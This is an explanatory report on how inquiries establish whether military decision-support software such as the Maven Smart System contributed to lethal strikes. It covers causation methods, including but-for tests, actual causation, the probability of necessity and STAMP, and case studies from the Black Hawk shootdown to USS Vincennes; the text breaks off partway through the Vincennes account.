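# How investigators establish whether decision-support AI contributed to a lethal error

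## What decision-support software does in an attack, and who investigates when it goes wrong

Military decision-support software gathers, classifies or ranks information, or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to use force to a person. The category is older than modern AI. It includes warship computers that track aircraft on a radar display and programs that search satellite pictures for missile launchers. When an attack that relied on such software kills civilians or the attacker's own soldiers, investigators have to work out how much the software and the people each contributed to the error. The answer depends on what happened between the first sensor reading and the explosion, and on who can examine the records.

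### From a nomination to a damage report

Armed forces call the process targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into deliberate targeting, for targets identified in time to include in a plan, and dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to include.

Years before a war, an analyst might notice a storage shed beside a naval pier in satellite pictures and nominate it as a possible target. The Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) describes what happens next. The nomination creates an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning data and legal notes on the shed. Once the entry meets certain quality standards, it moves to a list of candidate targets. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by checking that the shed is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional because vetting every target would overload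 the agencies, and the commander does not have to accept their answer. A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

If the shed is still a proposed target after these steps, planners match a weapon to it and estimate the harm to people nearby. The commander approves, changes or rejects the final list, and orders go out to the units. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes reviewers checking the targets once more in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack. After a crew releases the weapon, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack.

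The process for targeting a truck that leaves the shed in the middle of the war is shorter. The doctrine divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and these steps can overlap. If the aircraft that spots the truck can also attack it, the doctrine expects a much abbreviated approval. The two processes tend to go wrong differently, because the shed may have changed its use since somebody nominated it, while perhaps nobody has looked properly at a truck that appeared four minutes ago.

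### What Maven takes in and puts on the screen

The Maven Smart System is the main American software for this work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of it. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir builds the Smart System, which is the platform that users see. The image-recognition models are a separate part of the project, and the platform uses their results. An investigator has to distinguish the platform from the models, because a false label on the screen may come from a model whose output the platform only displays.

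At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and has drawn on more since. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video, and each appears in a yellow box. The operator, meaning the person who reads the output and acts on it or passes it on, can select a box and get a ranking of the aircraft or other weapons that could strike that target. The operator compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Damage reports then go back into the system, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system can turn them into new target lists within minutes.

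Maven could propose the shed by the pier as a target without a yellow box ever marking it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that Maven also proposes targets by cross-referencing military intelligence databases with public information. A proposal can therefore be based on a record that people wrote years earlier.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. A single system could in principle give investigators one time-stamped log of inputs, outputs and users' actions for the whole process. But a person used to look at the detection at each transfer, and a single system removes those transfers.

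Since late 2024 the system has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. CSIS says users can use such a model to question the data in ordinary language, search thousands of detections for patterns over time and develop possible courses of action. Albergotti adds that it scans and summarises documents.

It is less clear whether Claude picks targets. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Klare, however, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. These accounts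 may be compatible, because a model that summarises the files on forty sites and puts the summaries in order has influenced the choice, whether or not anyone would say that it created a target. The word "directly" is vague, and only the model's recorded inputs and outputs could show how much it influenced the choice.

The model can also change, so investigators would have to establish which one was running at the time of the attack. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude, while SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

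### The difference from an autonomous weapon

Much of the public debate is about weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's rules on these weapons, which are set out in Directive 3000.09. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A human-supervised weapon does the same while an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. These definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Maven fits none of them, because it makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them.

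The gap between the software's output and the attack can be very small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a Palantir representative described to Rozouvan an arrangement in which the software sends a target over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the attack simply by releasing the missile. Legally, a human has made the decision, but an inquiry would need to ask how much that person could have known about the target.

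Whether a system counts as a weapon also affects what evidence exists. Directive 3000.09 requires the weapons it covers to be tested under realistic conditions, and tested again after changes to how they operate. Software that only makes recommendations is not a weapon, so the directive creates no such test record for it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that AI in the Iran war was already advising on steps before and after a weapon is fired, where the directive's definitions fit badly. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

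### Six ways to contribute to an error

The first version of the directive, in 2012, listed causes of failure in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reproduced some of them: human error, failures of human-machine interaction, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. For software that makes recommendations, it helps to distinguish six causes of failure.

1. The output is wrong. The software labels a tractor as a launcher. Pentagon figures that became public in 2024, which Air Force Times cites, had Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports great improvement since 2024, so nobody should apply those numbers to a strike in 2026.

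2. The output is right and people misread it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. There really was a vehicle. The survivor says that it was carrying farm labourers home, and if so the mistake lay in the step from "vehicle" to "threat".

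3. The software passes on stale input. It handles the record correctly, but the world has changed since somebody made the record. This needs no AI. In 1999 the CIA worked from outdated maps and gave the military the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

4. The display confuses. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, from a group that tracks civilian harm, tells a fictional story built on technology that militaries now use. Its software scores residents from 1 to 10 for likely membership of the enemy army and classifies everyone from seven upwards as a member. A man who scores exactly seven gets the same classification as a man who scores ten.

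5. The pace leaves no time to check. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review the evidence. In reality, Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same worry from a hearing in Washington. The rate alone proves little, though, because many people review targets in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. An investigator needs to know how long a particular person had for a particular target.

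6. The software gives no warning. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images and find a new wall or gate. By Albergotti's account, reviewers ask for this comparison when something about a target already looks odd to them. If they notice nothing, it may never run. People who are used to hearing from a system when there is trouble may also take its silence as a good sign, which is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence.

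Several of these failures can occur in one attack, and they leave different traces. Running the software again on the recorded inputs may expose a wrong output, but it reveals little about whether the operator misread it. For that, investigators need the operator's account. They can identify stale input from the data's provenance, which records where the data came from and when somebody last checked it. A missing warning is the hardest to establish because the log has no entry for an alert the software never issued.

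### Who investigates

No single body examines all of this. The main kinds of inquiry differ in the evidence they can access and in their standard of proof, meaning how sure investigators must be before they state a finding.

| Inquiry | Who appoints it | What it may see | Standard of proof | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | A military commander | Classified records, logs, orders, interviews with those involved | More likely than not (US Army) | To inform the commander, who may then punish people or change procedures |
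| Safety board | The armed service | Wreckage, recordings, software, confidential testimony | No courtroom standard; it may name probable causes | To prevent a repeat |
| Civilian harm assessment | Usually the command responsible for the strike | Its own strike records and claims from outside | More likely than not (US) | To inform: did the strike hurt civilians, and how many? |
| Coroner's inquest (England and Wales) | Nobody; the law requires one after a violent death | What British authorities hold; it cannot compel a foreign military | More likely than not | To inform: who died, when, where and how |
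| Parliamentary inquiry | A legislature or one of its committees | Testimony, briefings, documents it can demand | None fixed | To inform lawmakers and the public |
| UN inquiry | Often the Human Rights Council | Witnesses and open sources; military records only if the state cooperates | Reasonable grounds to believe | To inform, and to help later prosecutions |
| Journalism | An editor | Open sources, interviews, leaks | Each outlet's own | To inform |

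The investigators with the best access are also the closest to the people they examine. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, a preliminary assessment led to a formal investigation that was to interview everyone from the planners to those who fired, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the results were still secret in July. The officer in charge of a command investigation answers the questions in the appointing order, so if none of them concern software, the report may contain nothing on it.

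US military safety boards can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements for discipline, which makes it easier for an operator to admit having relied too heavily on what the screen showed. Because of this promise, the public rarely reads the statements. The boards usually deal with accidents to a force's own people and equipment, so they may investigate friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, but seldom a strike on foreign civilians.

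For those civilians, the military usually conducts a civilian harm assessment, which does not have to establish why the strike went wrong. In the Barisha case, the military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Even a finding in his favour could have omitted any mention of Maven. Outside groups also make assessments, such as the Airwars (2026) entry on Minab, mostly from public material. This material can be enough to count the dead and identify a missile, but it does not normally show what was on an operator's screen.

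Coroners have legal powers, but these do not extend abroad. When an Oxford coroner examined the death of Matty Hull, a British soldier whom American pilots killed by mistake in Iraq in 2003, the United States at first refused to let the coroner use the cockpit recording. It relented after a newspaper published the footage.

Legislators can often only ask for information. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) mentions a letter in which Democratic senators asked whether AI had helped select targets, but nobody is required to answer such a letter. Committee hearings can uncover more. After the Belgrade bombing, CIA director George Tenet told a committee that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin, a problem that arose well before the crew dropped the bombs.

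Reporters cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but they can combine sources that official inquiries keep apart. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the Minab strike from video, open sources, human rights reports and interviews, including one with an anonymous official. Anonymous officials may be the only public source on what the software did, but readers cannot check what those officials saw or what they stand to gain.

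Two inquiries can reach different findings on the same evidence, without either being mistaken, if they use different standards of proof. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators also apply the standard to each claim separately, so they may be nearly certain whose missile it was, fairly sure that the software recommended the target, and unable to reach any finding on whether the recommendation made a difference.

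### Causing a death and being to blame for it

Public argument often confuses causing a death with being to blame for it. Albergotti's headline blames humans and clears AI, and the article's evidence concerns analysts who missed changes in satellite pictures. Even if the article is right about them and they deserve blame, the software may also have contributed. A system that displayed the old record, ranked it and shortened the time for checking would still be among the causes, although no court could punish it. An operator who follows a false label that any trained person would have trusted has also helped cause the deaths, but may be blameless. Any blame may then belong to whoever tested the system or put it into service.

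Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. He is probably right, but Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, so the same is true of every attack in which decision-support software worked as intended. That a human made the final decision does not show whether the software's recommendation changed it.

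## What it means to say that software contributed

The usual way to find out whether a recommendation changed a decision is to ask what would have happened without the recommendation. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people sue over injuries.

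Suppose a program misidentifies a clinic as a weapons store and recommends striking it. A reviewer approves the strike, and a missile kills people inside. If nobody would have considered striking the clinic without the recommendation, the recommendation is a but-for cause of the deaths. The reviewer's approval is also a but-for cause, because a refusal would have prevented the strike. A death can have many but-for causes, and proving one does not rule out the others.

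Investigators also use a looser term, "contributing factor", for something that made the harm more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. The term is useful when they can't be sure what would have happened without that factor, but they still have to explain what "more likely" means and what they are comparing against.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives strange answers when something else would have led to the same strike. For example, an informant might also name the clinic as a weapons store on the morning of the recommendation, and either message alone might be enough for the planners. They would then strike even if either message were missing, so neither is a but-for cause, and the test doesn't explain why they chose the clinic.

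In another version of the case, there is no informant, but an analyst has the same outdated list of sites that the program used. If the program had not recommended the clinic, the analyst would have nominated it by hand an hour later, so by the but-for test the recommendation caused nothing. But the program did recommend the clinic, and the analyst never nominated it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a legal example with the same structure, in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They would call fire A the cause, and by their account so would many juries, even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house.

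Cases like the analyst's are probably common in targeting, since software and people often draw on the same databases. The claim that "we would have hit it anyway" may then be true, and an inquiry needs a way to decide how much it excuses.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to ask the but-for question while holding some of the other facts fixed. They call a cause in this sense an actual cause. Their original definition let the investigator imagine some of those facts as different from what they were, which led to counterexamples. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the investigator to hold facts fixed only as they really were. His definition has three conditions:

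1. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly empty) such that, if those facts stay as they were and the candidate changes, the outcome does not happen.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

To apply this to the analyst with the outdated list, let R be 1 if the program recommends the clinic, and let A be 1 if the analyst nominates it by hand, which happens only when R is 0. Let S be 1 if there is a strike, which happens when either R or A is 1. In reality, R was 1, A was 0 and S was 1. Holding A at 0 and changing R to 0 makes S 0, so the recommendation is an actual cause of the strike.

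Halpern defends holding A at 0, even though the analyst would have acted, by arguing that we care about what actually happened. In his example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's rock never touches the bottle, and holding that fact fixed makes Suzy's throw the cause.

The informant case has a different result. Both messages arrived, and whichever facts we hold fixed, removing only one message would not have prevented the strike. Removing both would have, so the two messages together are the cause and each is part of it.

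Du and Chen (2026) turn this into a number in *Audita*, a system for auditing teams of AI agents and robots. The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the total number of things that must change and facts that must stay fixed. An ordinary but-for cause scores 1. The program and the informant each score one half, as does the program in the analyst's case. These scores are not shares of a total; in the first clinic example, the recommendation and the approval would both score 1.

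Du and Chen also treat an omission as a possible cause, as long as someone had a duty to act. An investigator could apply this to a warning that the software should have given but did not. Du and Chen record separately whether someone broke a duty and whether the breach made any difference, which keeps blame and causation apart.

The main objection to this approach is that the answer depends on which facts the investigator includes in the model. Suppose the model includes only that the clinic was on the list and that planners strike whatever is on the list. In that model the strike happens whatever the program does, so the recommendation is not a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give opposite answers. They consider this an advantage because people can then argue openly about which model describes the world better. That seems right for a courtroom, where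 both sides can propose a model. But in a command investigation one officer usually chooses what to include, and that choice may settle the answer before anyone has examined the software.

A more technical problem appears in an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. By Halpern's definition the antidote caused the survival, which sounds wrong, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. Yet the equations are the same as in the analyst's case. The victim lives if there is an antidote or no poison, and there is no poison only when there is no antidote. Any rule that uses only the equations must therefore treat the two cases alike. Halpern's remedy is to add judgements about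 which situations are normal, so applying the definition still requires judgement. He says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

### The probability of necessity

So far the examples have stipulated what the analyst would have done. A real investigator rarely knows this and may have to work with rates instead. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, or PN. Given that the recommendation and the strike both happened, PN is the probability that the strike would not have happened without the recommendation. Under two assumptions, it is

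PN = (P(strike given recommendation) − P(strike without it)) / P(strike given recommendation)

In an invented example, reviewers approve strikes on 95 of the 100 sites that a program flags. Without the flags, they would have approved 20 of those 95 strikes. The other 75 would not have happened, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 75/95, or about 0.79.

If the planners instead had a stale list of sites and would have used it to attack 90% of the flagged sites without the program, PN would fall to 5/95, or about 0.05. The program does the same thing in both cases and only the alternative differs, so an investigator could not determine which number is right by examining the software alone, however thoroughly.

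Under a standard of "more likely than not", the natural threshold is a PN of one half. When reviewers approve 95% of flagged sites, PN exceeds one half if they would have struck fewer than 47.5% of those sites without the flag. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used an equivalent rule for exposure to harmful substances, holding the exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, this rule is cautious, since a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half and PN can be that high even when the risk has not doubled.

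#### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that flagged and unflagged sites are alike in everything else that affects the chance of a strike. This will often be false. A program that works flags sites that already look suspicious, and reviewers working without it would have struck more of those sites than of the others. Suppose that the 20% comes from sites the program did not flag, while reviewers would have struck 60% of the flagged ones. The true PN is then about 0.37 instead of 0.79, which changes the finding from "probably necessary" to "probably not necessary".

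Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug, using numbers chosen to make the point. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a PN of only 0.125. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 of those who take the drug die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who do not. If 1,000 people choose the drug and 1,000 refuse it, the trial would lead us to expect 28 deaths among all 2,000 had nobody taken it. Those who refused it already account for all 28, so none of the drug's users would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, and the true PN is 1. The same problem can arise in targeting. An experiment on how flags affect reviewers gives an average effect. To apply it to a real strike, investigators also need to know which sites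 the software flagged in practice.

The formula also assumes that a recommendation never prevents a strike. A recommendation could prevent one if a sceptical reviewer orders new satellite pictures of every flagged site and sometimes finds a playground. The formula then gives only a lower limit on PN. Tian and Pearl's bounds put PN between 0.79 and 0.84 in the first invented case and between 0.05 and 0.11 in the second. The ranges are narrow because reviewers approve nearly everything the program flags.

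Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider what happens if chance plays a real part. A tired reviewer might approve a site at nine o'clock and reject the same site at ten, with no hidden reason for the difference. We then can't infer from the approval of a flagged site what the reviewer would have done without the flag. If there are no hidden influences, PN is the probability of no strike without a recommendation. That is 0.80 in the first case, almost the same as the original figure, and 0.10 in the second, about twice the original but still far below one half.

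Some statisticians distrust counterfactual reasoning. Watson and Beckers cite Dawid, who questions whether many problems need counterfactuals at all and stresses how much they require one to assume about outcomes that nobody observed. When a strike follows a software flag, nobody can observe what would have happened without the flag. The probability of necessity (PN) therefore describes a class of similar reviews, and people can dispute which reviews are similar. This is a good reason to report a range with its assumptions, but a weaker reason to avoid the question, because "the software made no difference" is also a claim about what would have happened.

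A recommendation can be an actual cause of a strike even when its probability of necessity (PN) is low. With the stale list, PN is 0.05, yet the recommendation is an actual cause of any strike it triggered before the planners reached that site by hand. An inquiry could truthfully report both that the recommendation led to the strike and that removing the software would probably have saved nobody.

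### Effects that pass through a later decision

The probability of necessity (PN) treats everything between the recommendation and the strike as a single step. Tian and Pearl warn that it is too crude for processes with several stages. A recommendation can affect a strike directly, for example by supplying the coordinates. It can also have a mediated effect, by changing what somebody does later. A reviewer who sees a high score might skip the check of recent pictures that would have revealed the clinic.

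Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how easily one can mismeasure these effects. He builds an artificial chain of four steps in which he already knows what each step does:

- An idle step produces 0 or 1 at random and affects nothing.
- A lookup produces 0 or 1 at random.
- Another idle step produces 0 or 1 at random and affects nothing.
- An execution step copies the lookup nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

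The outcome is the average of the lookup and the execution. In targeting, the lookup might be a program that retrieves a site's record, and the execution the step that turns it into a strike order. In the run that Mahale examines, both produced 1, so the outcome was 1.

To measure a step's effect, Mahale reruns that step with new random numbers and calculates how much the outcome changes on average. The result depends on how he handles the later steps. One method reruns them with new random numbers too. The other reuses their random numbers from the original run, so a later step's output changes only if its input changes.

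| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, the idle first step gets the same −0.50 as the decisive lookup. The idle step has no influence, but rerunning the chain from there also reruns the lookup, so the lookup's effect is credited to the idle step. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. An investigator who reran a targeting system from an early stage and got a different target could likewise wrongly attribute the change to that stage.

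Reusing the original randomness separates the two steps, and the lookup's effect then splits in half. Mahale finds the direct part by holding the execution at its original value and rerunning the lookup. The rest of the effect passes through the execution.

But this method fails in about one run in ten. When the execution reverses the lookup, the two always have opposite values, so their average is one half whatever the lookup produces. The lookup's total effect is then zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. The effects cancel exactly only because Mahale gives the two paths equal weight, which he chose as the worst case for his own method. Still, an investigator who gets a zero from one run cannot conclude that the step did nothing.

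A result of zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If a step always produces the same output, rerunning it has no effect, however important the step was. Many image classifiers give the same label to the same picture every time. To learn how such a label affected the outcome, investigators have to substitute a different label and trace the consequences.

Investigators cannot always divide software's effect into percentages, because it can affect a decision in opposing ways. Mahale describes a lookup that supports approval directly but also causes a later check to raise an alarm. In one of his numerical examples, the total effect is 0.30 and the mediated effect is 0.40, so the mediated "share" would be 133%. Investigators who find that software was "40% responsible" for a strike would need to explain carefully what the 40% measures.

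Investigators also choose which question to ask. Mahale compares his method with Shah's earlier rule, which looks for the point at which the outcome became settled. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule always picks the execution, while Mahale's method picks the lookup in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible. When Petraeus said that a human made the final decision in Minab, he answered Shah's question but not Mahale's.

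All of this comes from an artificial chain. Mahale planned to experiment on a working system but did not have one. Strikes add a difficulty that his chain lacks, because people take some of the steps. Nobody can rerun a reviewer's decision the way they can rerun a program from its logged random numbers, because a log can't record the reviewer's state of mind. For the human steps, investigators have to rely on rates from similar decisions or on what the reviewer tells them.

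### Looking for failed controls instead

In all of these tests, the investigator starts with a candidate cause and asks what difference it made. The MIT engineer Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that this is a poor way to understand accidents. An investigator who traces events backwards has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point is arbitrary. Investigators looking for someone to blame often stop at the first person who seems suitable.

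Leveson's example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for permission to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the navigation computer. R was the code for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry, including a hurried crew, a computer that gave no warning and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

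She also shows that software can contribute to an accident without malfunctioning. The programmers of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor in England had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged if any fault occurred. A signal indicated low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had barely begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the flow low, as specified, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. A targeting program could likewise contribute to a lethal error by correctly ranking an outdated record.

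Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Investigators list the constraints that should have prevented the accident, such as "pilots must not fire at friendly aircraft", and identify who or what should have enforced them at each level, from the equipment to the high command. They then ask why each control failed. Someone may have given no instruction, misunderstood the situation or never received the feedback that would have corrected the misunderstanding.

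#### The Black Hawk shootdown

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey apply this to a case that involved decision-support software. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Investigators found no single cause in two years of work, and an Air Force official familiar with the inquiries counted over 130 mistakes.

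The radar display was one factor. When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their signals faded. The computer kept moving their tracks at the last known speed and direction, but the letter H that marked them as helicopters disappeared. A surveillance officer sent an arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about the symbol. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. At his court-martial, the director said that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed and had considered it more accurate to drop the symbol than to send commanders a position that might be false.

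It is hard to say whether the missing H was a but-for cause. The H returned just before the attack, but nobody warned the pilots. One controller knew the helicopters were in the area but thought they were near its edge. An earlier reminder might have helped, or the crew might have ignored that too.

Analysts using STAMP examine why so much depended on the symbol. The fighter pilots had heard repeatedly that there would be no friendly helicopters in the area. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks that these two carried. The helicopters' radios could not communicate with the fighters' radios in their usual mode. The AWACS crew had trained together in one simulator session instead of two, with outdated maps and no Black Hawks on the list of friendly aircraft. Higher in the chain of command, the F-16 squadron received the helicopters' flight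 schedules but the F-15 squadron did not. The task force commander flew with the F-16s and assumed that everyone had the same information.

Leveson and colleagues write that the accident looks like gross error by the pilots and the AWACS crew if only the last few minutes are considered. The wider analysis explains why several people with different jobs made compatible mistakes on the same morning, without excusing those mistakes. *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), an MIT thesis, applies the same method to the Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

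#### Objections to STAMP

STAMP was not designed to measure anyone's contribution, so its list of failed controls does not show whether the display mattered more than the radios, or whether the deaths would probably have happened without either. This is a serious gap for an inquiry that must decide whether the software contributed. A long list can also suit an institution that would rather spread responsibility over everyone than discipline anyone, although Leveson's aim is to prevent future accidents.

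Analysts also disagree when they use STAMP. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors, while two analyses using a rival method, AcciMap, shared 38%. The overlap between the two methods was only 8%. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners used STAMP and two rival methods on a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods, though agreement between different analysts was significantly higher with STAMP. The researchers gave participants the list of contributing factors. Real investigators have to find the factors themselves, so they may well agree less.

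The method is also slow. *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach for analyzing the factors influencing building collapse*, a study of collapses in China, criticizes the method for demanding great expertise and making it hard to compile statistics across many accidents. That would be a problem for a military that wanted to compare hundreds of strikes.

Investigators can still combine the two approaches. Halpern's definition requires a list of variables, and an investigator who starts from the software alone might leave out a flight schedule that reached one squadron but not another. A STAMP analysis can supply that list, and the investigator can then ask what would have changed without each item. Both approaches require a record of what the software displayed and what the people involved knew at the time.

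## Machine recordings: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Much of the crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's tapes recorded a climbing airliner. Investigators could therefore compare the data in the ship's computers with what people remembered seeing, almost second by second.

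General George Crist, who led US Central Command, ordered a command investigation the same day and appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty from his own staff to conduct it. Fogarty's findings make up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report also contains reviews, called endorsements, by Crist and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

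### What the ship recorded

Aegis, the ship's combat system, connected a long-range radar to computers that tracked aircraft, displayed them and controlled the missiles. It could follow many aircraft at once but could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and its radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. The crew had to identify each aircraft.

They did this in a control room called the Combat Information Center. Four large screens showed everyone the positions of ships and aircraft, but not their current altitudes. To find an altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft on a console and read a small display, which also gave its track number, course, speed and identification codes. Aircraft transmit these codes automatically in response to a signal from a ship's equipment. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, and Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout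 its flight. The Airbus had no equipment for Mode II, which military aircraft use. American intelligence associated Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s.

Three of the Aegis computers recorded their data on magnetic tape: the radar's, the one that maintained the tactical picture and the one that controlled the weapons. A courier left the ship with the tapes two days after the shootdown, and staff at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. The laboratory's analysts lost less than 1% of one unimportant tape, and their chief said they had never worked with better data. They could reconstruct the airliner's path and codes, the messages ships exchanged over the Link 11 data link, and which buttons many of the console operators pressed. A separate recorder had captured the ship's radio warnings.

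### From take-off to launch

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 06:47 Greenwich time, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. The ship's radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran.

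The F-14 identification first arose at about 06:50, when the identification supervisor announced that he had seen code 1100 in Mode II. The Aegis computers held only the civilian code for this aircraft. Fogarty traced the discrepancy to a separate device for checking codes, whose operator had to set by hand the distance at which it picked up replies. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his console moved towards the ship, but the device stayed set to a distance near the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the code could have been an accurate reading from a military aircraft on the ground.

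Another operator then added the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screen, so anyone looking at it saw a person's conclusion displayed among the radar data.

Meanwhile, the recorded warnings that the crew broadcast gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51 and 10,000 feet at 06:52, which matched the tapes. At least one person was therefore reading the right track, even though the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter". An officer who saw the aircraft climbing jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away, and they had agreed, but he waited when it reached that distance.

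By Fogarty's account, the information reaching Rogers was correct until 06:53:45, when the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted man who managed the air picture, then began calling out falling altitudes over an internal voice circuit. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner while it was still climbing, at 13,500 feet.

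The U.S. Department of Defense report gives the altitudes that members of the crew remembered alongside those on the tapes.

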